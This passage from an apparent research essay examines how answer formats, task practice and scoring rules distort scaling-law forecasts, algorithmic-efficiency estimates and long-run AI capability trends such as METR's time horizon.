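They also fitted a straight line of accuracy against the logarithm of compute, with no flat stretch at the start. Its R² (the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for) was 0.63 before practice and 0.95 after 64,000 examples. The pattern was similar on GSM8K. R² measures how well a line fits the models used to draw it, which is an easier test than predicting a larger model left out of the fit.

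Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, did try to predict larger models. They used saved stages of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Instead of compute, they measured scale by pretraining loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Fine-tuning moved the take-off to weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. They described the shift with what they call an emergence law:

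E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

E is the pretraining loss at which scores take off after fine-tuning on D examples, and k, α and C are constants to fit. To predict the take-off without fine-tuning, they set D to the handful of solved examples in an ordinary prompt. They fitted the law only to the 3-billion-parameter models, nearly all of which scored at or near chance without fine-tuning. On all four benchmarks they tried, the prediction was within 0.1 units of loss of the point where the larger models' scores took off.

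The method can't predict very far ahead. Snell and colleagues could predict the take-off from models with about a quarter of the necessary compute on MMLU and GSM8K, but needed models with about half on CommonsenseQA and on CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. They note that OpenAI had made predictions across a thousandfold difference in compute for tasks on which scores had already taken off. The law predicts when scores will start to rise, but not how high they will go. Nobody can check their prediction that Llama 2 scores on APPS, a hard programming benchmark, would take off at about 325 billion parameters, because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

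Neither study shows what the models learned from practice. For MMLU, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models on the benchmark's test questions and scored them on a separate set, so the models could have learned some of the subject matter. Learning the format is a more likely explanation for the shift Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, because their practice questions taught little about MMLU's subjects.

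### Could the scoring rule cause the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offer a rival explanation. They argue that models improve smoothly and that researchers create the jumps by choosing scoring rules that distort the improvement. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts:

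accuracy ≈ p^L

If p is the chance of getting each token right and an answer has five tokens, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 3% to 17% to 59%. The two steps in p are equal, but accuracy rises by 14 points in the first and 42 in the second. The average number of wrong tokens falls in a straight line, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

They tested this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. As the models grew, exact-match accuracy jumped on the longer answers, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, used one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules: exact match, or multiple choice scored by the most probable option.

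For multiple choice, they recommend the Brier score, which uses all the probabilities the model gives to the options:

Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability of option i, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. On the plant question, the model gave A to D probabilities of 0.31, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.18, and B was correct, so its Brier score is 0.71. If 0.05 moved from A to B, the model's answer would change from wrong to right, but its Brier score would fall only to 0.61. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to this score for Google's LaMDA models, the jumps they had picked out on BIG-Bench disappeared.

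The jump on MMLU remains under continuous measures. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues computed Brier scores for MMLU in letter format and found a sharp improvement between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. They found the same for ARC and HellaSwag when models answered by letter. Snell and colleagues scored MMLU and CommonsenseQA by the probability of the correct answer and also found jumps.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) explains why a Brier score can seem to improve before the jump. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, the best possible score without using the question. Weaker models score worse and approach 0.75 as they improve. For instance, a model that is always certain of A averages 1.5 when the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. If it starts to spread its probability evenly, its score halves,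 although it is no better at identifying the correct answer.

A continuous score doesn't remove the jump on MMLU because it is still calculated from the probabilities of the answer letters. If a model can't connect its preference for carbon dioxide to the letter B, those probabilities contain almost no information about what it knows. Switching to the cloze format does smooth out the jump. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that cloze scores on multiple-choice benchmarks rise more smoothly and predictably with compute, even with ordinary accuracy as the scoring rule.

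The metric explanation still works well for arithmetic with long answers, and a test can have both problems. But it doesn't explain every other case either. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* reports three tasks with written answers where scores jumped under every available metric, including ones that give partial credit. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also argues that Schaeffer and colleagues defined a jump too strictly in their BIG-Bench analysis. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5 on their scale of emergence, far below the threshold of 100.

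### Forecasting cloze scores from a ladder of small models

These findings suggest a procedure for forecasting a benchmark score:

1. Take several small models trained in the same way as the planned large one.
2. Score them in cloze format, or give them all the same practice and score them by letter.
3. Fit a curve and extend it to the large model's size.
4. Convert the result into the format in which people will judge the large model.

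In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) carried out the first three steps in cloze format. They trained 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used them to predict the performance of two OLMo 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Training the small models took about 1% of the compute used for the two large ones.

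Their forecast has two stages. The first predicts the task loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer, per byte of text:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants to fit. The second stage converts this loss into cloze accuracy with an S-curve. On the fitted curve for MMLU, a fall in loss from 1.0 to 0.75 raises accuracy from about 36% to 52%. The task loss is useful because it keeps falling as small models grow, even where their accuracy barely changes.

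These are the differences between predicted and actual accuracy, in points:

| Benchmark | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa (everyday social situations) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 |

An error of half a point on MMLU is remarkably small for models that cost so little, but errors of 10 points on ARC would make most forecasts useless. Bhagia and colleagues found that errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where a small model's loss fluctuated more near the end of its training. Forecasters can measure this fluctuation before the large model exists. Predicting from the model's loss on ordinary web text worked much better for ARC, with errors of 0.9 and 2.5 points on ARC-Challenge, but made the MMLU forecasts worse.

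*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identified a weakness in the second stage. Whether a model answers correctly depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. If a larger model gives the correct answer, "carbon dioxide", a higher probability than a smaller model did, but gives "oxygen" a higher one still, its task loss improves and its answer is still wrong. Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that includes the wrong options, which helped on four of the eight benchmarks but increased the MMLU error to about 10 points.

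Researchers disagree about whether the two stages are needed. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from model size and data, their average error was over 30 points. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that, for models of up to 17 billion parameters, direct forecasts extrapolated better than two-stage ones, in which the errors of both stages can add up. They used a different curve from Bhagia and colleagues, and their simplest version holds the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed, so the shape of the curve probably matters more than the number of stages.

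A prediction method that works on some benchmarks may not work on others. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-analysed existing data and found that benchmark scores closely followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network, instead of fitting a fixed curve, to extrapolate a model's record of scores and losses. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves. But it needs existing scores from the model being predicted, so it is more useful to a developer partway through a training run than to someone forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet.

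### Converting the forecast into letter scores

The procedure often fails at the fourth step. Bhagia and colleagues also tried to predict letter scores, but the small models scored too close to chance to be useful. They then looked at saved checkpoints of the large models and found that letter accuracy stayed at chance, rose rapidly, and then grew slowly. No S-curve of accuracy against task loss could fit all three phases.

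The rapid rise came at the same point in training on every benchmark, at around 70,000 steps for the 7B model and 20,000 for the 13B model. A model is unlikely to learn about science, social situations and household tasks all at once, so a shared skill such as symbol binding is a better explanation. By the usual estimate, each model had used about 1.2 or 1.3 × 10²² FLOP by then, which is close to the take-off point Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found for older models before practice.

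A forecaster still can't treat 10²² FLOP as a constant. The first OLMo-7B still scored near chance on letter questions at the end of training, although it had used more compute than OLMo-7B-0424, which learned the format partway through training. The two models had almost the same MMLU score in cloze format but were 26 points apart in letter format, so no single formula can convert cloze scores into letter scores. The conversion depends on how much practice with the letter format the training data contains, which outsiders rarely know.

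Bhagia and colleagues did forecast letter-answer scores on MMLU accurately, with errors of 0.3 and 0.4 points, by fitting only the third phase. They needed data from the first half of the 7B model's training and the first quarter of the 13B model's, and they had to fit a separate curve for each model. This method could help a developer decide whether to finish a run, but the data it needs come too late for most forecasts.

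Equal practice makes the conversion unnecessary, because the small models can then answer by letter. The forecast assumes that the large model has had similar practice, which is reasonable for current models because developers routinely include such data in training. It would be too high for a base model trained only on text with few exam questions. Cloze forecasts are too low for strong models, which do much better when they can see the options.

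### Giving small models hints

Small models often score near zero on benchmarks with written answers, and cloze scoring isn't available because there are no answer options to compare. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) makes such benchmarks easier by showing the model part of a worked solution, either the first part or the full text with a random share of its words hidden. In a third method, a stronger model that has seen the whole solution influences each token the tested model writes.

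Scores rise smoothly as the hints grow, even for models that score near zero without them. They therefore fit one S-curve to compute and hints together. Its central term is:

β₁ × log C + β₂ × H + β₃

C is training compute, H is the amount of help, and the β values are constants. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 10, revealing a tenth of the solution would help as much as tripling the compute. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for the original benchmark in its original format.

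They tested this on Delphi, a series of models trained on the same kind of data with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. The third method predicted the largest model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 points, using only models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP. An ordinary fit to the same models was 13 points too low, and including models of up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. Across GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. On AIME, an ordinary fit to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32B model would score nearly 100%. It scored 12%, and the forecast with hints was off by 3.0 points.

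The comparison somewhat favours hints, because the main results leave out families in which every model already scored above zero, and those families give an ordinary fit more usable data. The Delphi forecasts also depended on training several copies of most models and averaging their scores. With one copy at each level of compute, the average error was 10.2 points instead of 3.3. And the method needs a correct worked solution to every problem, which will be harder to get as benchmarks become more difficult.

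Hints also don't separate knowledge from format. In the GSM8K tests, a reply without four hash signs before the answer counted as wrong. The prompt included five solved examples, so most models probably picked up this convention. But the forecast would still include any points a larger model gained by following it more reliably.

All these methods need a suitable set of smaller models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that most forecasting methods require either one family trained at several sizes or useful scores from many different models, and neither is available for a new architecture. A company can train its own small models before a large one. Outsiders forecasting its next release usually have to use open models, which may have had more or less practice with the test's format than the company's models.

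## Correcting the estimated rate of progress

Many AI forecasts combine the growth rate of training compute with the rate of progress in algorithmic efficiency. A model is more efficient in this sense if it needs less training compute to reach a given level of capability. Researchers can't observe efficiency directly, so they infer it from benchmark scores. If a newer model outscores an older one trained with the same compute, they credit the difference to better algorithms and data. This method also counts points gained by learning the answer format as efficiency gains.

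### From points to compute

To convert a score gain into an efficiency gain, a researcher needs to know how many points a tenfold increase in compute normally adds:

compute multiplier = 10^(gain at equal compute / points per tenfold compute)

In the earlier invented example, newer models led by 7 points on MMLU at equal compute, and tenfold compute added 15 points. If the newer models gained those 7 points by learning the answer format, the gain would still look equivalent to using 10^(7/15), or 2.9, times as much compute. If it took 18 months, developers would seem to have been doubling their training efficiency every year, even though nobody had found a better way to train a model.

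The result depends heavily on the assumed slope and on the period:

| Points per tenfold compute | 7 points look like | Per year, over 18 months | Per year, over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0× | 2.9× | 1.4× |
| 15 | 2.9× | 2.0× | 1.2× |
| 20 | 2.2× | 1.7× | 1.2× |

Models learn a format once, so the longer the period, the less it adds to the yearly rate.

Efficiency gains multiply, so removing half the points from a lead reduces the efficiency multiplier to its square root rather than halving it. Suppose newer models score 14 points higher than older ones at equal compute, and 7 of those points come from learning the answer format. The full lead appears equivalent to 8.6 times the compute, or 4.2 times a year over 18 months. Without the format points, it is equivalent to 2.9 times the compute, or 2.0 times a year.

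Format can also distort the slope. If larger models are better at answering by letter, some of the 15 points gained per tenfold increase in compute also come from format. If only 10 of them come from knowledge, the remaining 7-point lead is worth 10^(7/10), or 5.0 times the compute, and the yearly rate is 2.9. A researcher who corrected the lead but not the slope would have cut the estimate too far, from 4.2 to 2.0. The lead and the slope should both be measured on models that have had the same practice.

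### An advance that shrank sixfold

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also measured progress among the best models instead of the average ones. For each amount of compute, they took the highest accuracy that any model had reached with that much compute or less. They drew this frontier once for models from before November 2023 and once for all 56 models, and used the area between the two lines as their measure of progress. On MMLU, the area after the models had equal practice was about a sixth of the area for ordinary scores.

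The area is the average gain in points multiplied by the range of compute, so over the same range the average gain also fell to about a sixth of its original value. A 7-point advance would shrink to 1.2 points. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, the compute multiplier would fall from 2.9 to 1.2, and an apparent efficiency gain of 190% would fall to 20%.

In the regression on all 56 models, no advance remained after practice, while the frontier still shows a modest one. Both can be true because the regression compares averages and the frontier follows only the strongest models. The exact factor of six is uncertain, however, because only a handful of models set the frontier, and one that responded unusually well to fine-tuning could change the area noticeably.

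Other researchers have argued that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reply that training on the test task is "possibly the primary" way to improve that efficiency. Their evidence covers open base models up to mid-2024, and some published estimates of efficiency don't use question-and-answer benchmarks, so it doesn't follow that every estimate is several times too high.

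### Estimates with and without an answer format

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used text prediction. They collected results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text, and fitted a curve of this form:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−at) + (B/D^β) × e^(−bt)

L is the loss on this text, N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and t is the time in years. The rates a and b describe how fast the loss falls when model size and data stay the same. Ho and colleagues used these rates to calculate how long progress takes to make a parameter, or a token, twice as effective. If parameters became twice as effective every 24 months and tokens every 12, compute would become twice as effective every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

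"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, efficiency rises roughly threefold each year. The paper measured how well models predict text, a test with no questions, answer options or labels, so learning to answer by letter can't have raised the estimate.

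An estimate free of format effects can still be wrong for other reasons. Researchers may have adopted more favorable test settings over time, and training on more encyclopedia-like text would make models better at predicting Wikipedia. The method also can't separate better algorithms from better data. A 2026 essay on these estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, raises a more serious problem, which is that the curve assumes all developers are equally efficient at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could badly distort the result, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower.

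The estimate most susceptible to format effects comes from the same essay. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI used the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models to estimate how much more compute GPT-3 would have needed to match the newer model. The result implies that training-compute efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 per year. GPT-3 was poor at linking letters to options, so part of the score difference almost certainly comes from format. The newer model also reasons before it answers, which uses extra compute during the test.

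Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of compute:

C = k × ln F + b

In the equation C = k ln F + b, C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, and b is its algorithmic quality. Within three Llama families, each made up of models that share a training recipe, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Using one Llama family at a time gave factors from 1 to 50, and other methods in the same paper gave central estimates from 2.7 to 20.

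Answer formats could make this estimate too high or too low. If newer models are better at the formats, b rises too fast, which raises the estimate. If the larger Llama models are better at them than the smaller ones, k is too large, which lowers it. The paper also checked whether models looked more capable on benchmarks that developers report than on ones they don't. The difference was 0.12 units, equivalent to about twice the compute, and wasn't statistically significant. But the check used only benchmarks from 2024 onward, when most developers had already trained their models to answer by letter.

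The highest estimate comes from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls after someone first reaches it. For each score on an index of benchmarks, the analysis finds the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fits a line through their compute over time. For 2023 to 2025, the median line implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average of the lines implies a factor of 60. The author's overall estimate is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

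How much could format change these figures? The last column of this table assumes that learning formats gave models a one-time boost equal to 2.9 times the compute during each period:

| Estimate | Scores used | Years covered | Published gain per year | Without the format boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction | 11 | about 3× | No change |
| GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | MMLU | 5.2 | 2–5× | 1.6–4.1× |
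| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 38 benchmarks | about 2.5 | 6× | 3.9× |
| MIRI | Benchmark index | about 2.5 | 16–60× | 10–39× |

The boost may be too small for GPT-3. If the answer format lowered its MMLU score by 20 points, the second row would fall to between 1.1 and 2.8. The boost is probably too large for the last two rows, since many of their benchmarks don't use lettered answers and the series begin around the time of GPT-4, which already answered by letter well.

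Learning answer formats can't explain why the estimates disagree so much. To lower MIRI's estimate from 16-fold a year to the 3-fold a year estimated from text prediction, it would need to have had the same effect as 66 times the compute over two and a half years, or to have added 27 points on every benchmark in the index. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output, is a more likely cause of fast catch-up. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. Estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

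Epoch AI's best guess, including training after pretraining, is a gain of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The essay says that developers target benchmarks in ways that don't fully carry over to real use, which inflates the estimates. It recommends only slightly more skepticism, because models do generalize to some extent, but says it can't quantify the adjustment. The sixfold shrinkage supports a larger correction for MMLU scores in 2023 and 2024, but a small one seems reasonable for an average over many kinds of benchmark.

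### Better data and larger scale

Even estimates with no format effect may not measure a steady flow of new algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reconstruct the efficiency gains of 2012 to 2023 from individual inventions. They trained small models with and without each one and measured the effect on text prediction. Together, the changes they tested increased the efficiency of small models by a factor of less than 10, whereas Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies a factor of 22,000 over the whole period.

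Most of the difference came from inventions that help more as compute grows. The main one was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM. Extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, that change alone had the same effect as multiplying compute by 352. A better balance between model size and data multiplied the gain by another 3.7. With the smaller changes, the total gain was a factor of 3,360, or a factor of 2.1 per year. These figures are rough because the extrapolation covers several powers of ten.

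A gain of this kind can make a single invention look like continuing progress. If developers adopt the transformer once and then only increase compute, their efficiency relative to the LSTM appears to grow every year. In one projection by Gundlach and colleagues, the same series of modern models improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

Better data is the other main explanation, and it is harder to separate from format. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a skeptical essay from 2026, argues that better data probably raises benchmark scores more than it improves text prediction. Its example is nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. The essay offers a possible breakdown of the 600-fold saving:

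| Source | Saving |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |

These are guesses. If they are right, everything except hardware improved by a factor of 100, or 1.9 times a year. Without the better data, the rate would have been 1.4 times a year. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and nanochat on selected educational pages. Models can learn facts from educational pages, but these pages may also contain more questions with answers than the ones Reddit users linked to.

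The same doubt applies to datasets that developers describe as higher-quality. Gundlach and colleagues cite a claim that one of them, DCLM-Baseline, makes training 10 times as efficient, while most older web datasets are within a factor of 3 of one another. Its creators selected web pages that resembled a popular dataset for training assistants. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that models trained on such datasets may score well largely because the data contain more task practice. Testers could check this by giving models trained on the old and new data equal task practice and then comparing them again.

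Forecasters should treat these causes differently. Gains from learning an answer format won't recur unless the tests change. Gains that depend on scale continue only while compute grows, so a forecaster who treats them as independent of compute will overestimate future progress if compute growth slows. Data improvements might continue, but if developers aim them at particular benchmarks, scores will rise faster than general ability.

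### Carrying the correction into a forecast

Correcting an efficiency estimate usually changes a forecast by less than it changes the estimate, because the forecast also includes growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1 times a year in the compute behind notable models. At 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, that adds 9.2 points a year. In the earlier example, newer models gained 14 points in 18 months at equal compute, or 9.3 points a year, and half of that gain came from learning the answer format. Removing the format gain halves the yearly efficiency multiplier but lowers the forecast rate of progress by only a quarter, from 18.5 to 13.9 points a year.

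The same correction can matter more for forecasts of AI speeding up its own development. The Epoch AI essay describes a common model in which progress feeds on itself if doubling total research effort more than doubles efficiency. The returns to research are 1 at that threshold. They are proportional to the logarithm of the efficiency gain, so cutting the gain from 4.2 to 2.0 times a year halves them. An estimate of 1.4, which implies an accelerating loop, would fall to 0.7, and the model would then predict that the loop dies out.

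Many forecasters skip efficiency and extend the scores themselves. Suppose a score rises from 40% to 60% in two years, and 7 of the 20 points are format. The time needed to reach a target is:

years to target = (target − current score) / ((gain − format gain) / years observed)

The correction lowers the slope from 10 to 6.5 points a year, which increases the projected time to reach 85% from 2.5 to 3.8 years. On a log-odds curve, which slows as scores approach 100%, the projected time increases from 3.3 to 5.1 years.

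The corrected forecast still starts from 60%, because the model keeps the format skill it has learned. Starting from 53% would subtract the same 7 points twice. The lower starting point is right only for estimating when models would reach 85% without any help from format skill. At 6.5 points a year, that would take 4.9 years.

The wait grows faster as the format gain gets larger. It is 2.9 years if the format gain was 3 points instead of 7, and 5.6 years if it was 11. Because the format gain is uncertain, a forecaster should calculate the wait for a range of values instead of correcting once with the average.

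### When the forecast comes before the format

The same 7 points can make a forecast too low. Suppose the forecaster in the example had made a prediction two years earlier, when models scored 40% and had been improving by 6.5 points a year through knowledge alone. The forecast would have missed the format gain entirely:

| Forecast made | Slope used | Predicted score two years later | Actual score | Error |
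|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before models learn the format | 6.5 | 53% | 60% | 7 points too low |
| Just after they learn it | 10 | 80% | 73% | 7 points too high |
| Two years after that, using only the latest two years | 6.5 | 86% | 86% | None |

Learning a format therefore makes forecasts too low if it happens after the forecast, and too high if it happens during the years used to fit the trend. A forecaster who was surprised by the jump in scores and then adopted the steeper slope would forecast too low at first and too high afterward.

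Before applying a correction, a forecaster should check whether current models already handle the format. If weak models score near chance when answering by letter but score well in cloze form, most of the format gain is still to come, and the forecast should go up. If letter scores have recently risen much faster than cloze scores, the forecast should go down.

### How the 2021 forecasts turned out

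In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a contest to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks. Professional forecasters competed for prizes on the platform Hypermind, and the first predictions were for June 30, 2022. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported the results for the two language benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Answer format | Forecast | Actual score |
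|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | Free response | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Letter | 57.1% | about 68% |

Both results lay far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Hypermind limited how wide a distribution could be, which made the forecasts look more confident than some forecasters were. But Samotsvety, a forecasting group that worked without this limit, also underestimated progress on MATH. The 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026. On a test of recognizing images altered to fool the model, however, scores rose more slowly than forecast.

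A downward correction for format would have made the MATH and MMLU forecasts worse. That doesn't show that format had no effect, because the forecasts came before most of the developments described in earlier sections. The MMLU forecasts may fit the first row of the table above. They missed by about 11 points, and a format gain of 7 points would account for most of that. Confirming this would require scoring the record-holding models of 2021 and 2022 in both formats.

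The MATH result makes format an unlikely explanation for the forecast errors as a whole. MATH has no answer options, so symbol binding can't have helped, yet the forecast error was more than three times as large as on MMLU. Forecasters also had little to extrapolate from, since the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. They seem to have underestimated how quickly models would learn to solve the problems.

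Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH record had reached 69.6% by June 2023. A version of GPT-4 set that record after its developers trained it on its own correct solutions, laid out one step per line. They wrote that this training was meant "only to teach the generator to produce solutions in the desired format." Steinhardt nevertheless made a rough guess that it accounted for about 8 points of an 18-point gain, noting that similar training had raised another model's GSM8K score from 74% to 82%. Learning to write out steps can also help a model reason, so 8 points is an upper limit on what format contributed.

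Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. In July 2022 their median prediction for the following June was 72.5%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Steinhardt credited most of the gain to larger models. Unlike Hypermind's forecasters, those on Metaculus gave the actual results a reasonable probability, as did Steinhardt in his published forecast. Forecasters could therefore do well without explicitly correcting for format, at least over one year.

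Later forecasts have been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, and FrontierMath, which tests difficult mathematics. The median was fairly close on tests of fixing software and using a computer, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. One likely reason for the Cybench error is that some forecasters reasoned from how hard the benchmark seemed instead of extending the trend in its scores.

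In none of these forecasts did scores fall well short of the extended trend, as they should just after a gain from format learning. Developers may have kept teaching models new formats quickly enough to sustain the trends, or format learning may have contributed little on these benchmarks. Forecasters therefore need direct evidence of a recent gain from format learning before they lower a score forecast. The record doesn't show whether forecasts of what models can do outside the tests were too high, because the contests covered only scores.

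## Testing long-run capability trends for format effects

Most benchmarks reach their ceiling within a few years, so many forecasters now extrapolate trends in broader measures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of tasks that AI agents (models that act through software tools) can complete. Ho and colleagues' 2025 capability scale combines scores from 38 benchmarks. Both trends begin with models that handled test formats badly and end with models that handle them well, so learning formats could have made either trend too steep.

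### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes skilled people two hours. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the horizon isn't how long the model works.

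The original version used 170 tasks from three collections:

| Collection | Tasks | Time people need | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Answers one short question |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Works on a computer through tools |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Does machine learning research through tools |

Each model attempts each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fit a curve to its results:

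P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. For a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6 (about average), the curve gives a 23% chance of success on a four-hour task and an 80% chance on a 12-minute one.

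The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the best models' horizons, plotted against release date. GPT-2, released in 2019, has a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, has a horizon of 110 minutes. On this line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the short tasks

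METR wrote the SWAA tasks to measure models from before 2023, which fail everything longer than a minute. Three of the five types are multiple choice: the model picks a file, the team that should handle an alert, or the right response to a request. In one question, the model sees four numbered file names and picks the file most likely to have a password in it. In the other two types, the model fills in a missing word of code or solves a simple arithmetic problem. METR first showed the models a few solved examples, in a prompt it had developed on separate tasks.

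| Model | Success on SWAA | Success on HCAST |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | Not run, counted as 0% |
| davinci-002 (in place of GPT-3) | 65% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% |

The positions of the first two models on the trend line, GPT-2 and GPT-3, depend entirely on SWAA. GPT-2's context window is too short for METR's agent software, so Kwa and colleagues gave it zeros on the longer tasks. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3, so the researchers tested davinci-002, which OpenAI advertises as equivalent, and plotted the result at GPT-3's release date. If OpenAI trained davinci-002 on more exam-like text than GPT-3, the point for 2020 is too high and the early trend too flat.

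GPT-2's horizon could be too long or too short. GPT-2 would get a quarter of the four-option questions right by guessing, and the fitted curve doesn't correct for that, which makes its horizon too long. Kwa and colleagues report that leaving out this correction affects only GPT-2 and GPT-3 and doesn't meaningfully change the study's results. But Robinson and colleagues showed that GPT-2 was also poor at linking options to labels, which would make its horizon too short. The solved examples probably only partly fixed this.

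This table shows what a fourfold error in either direction would do to a line drawn through only GPT-2 and o3:

| GPT-2's true horizon | Possible cause of the error | Doubling time | From o3 to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | Lucky guesses | 165 days | 2.9 years |
| 2 seconds | No error | 193 days | 3.4 years |
| 8 seconds | Trouble with numbered options | 232 days | 4.1 years |

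The published line is fitted to 12 models, so an error in one of them matters less than this. Still, an error in the oldest point changes the slope, which shifts the forecast more than an error that affects all models equally. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, halving every horizon delays the forecast date for a one-month horizon (167 working hours) by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years.

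OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, so a cloze test could settle part of the question. But only METR can easily run the test, because it has made just one of the 66 SWAA tasks public.

### The trend without the short tasks

Kwa and colleagues also fitted the trend without SWAA, using only models from 2023 onward. An early version of their analysis gave a doubling time of 191 days, compared with 212 for the full series, so the two growth rates were within 11% of each other. After they added o3, the doubling time was 172 days for the recent trend and 207 for the full series, which makes the recent trend about 20% faster. They consider this difference within the margin of error.

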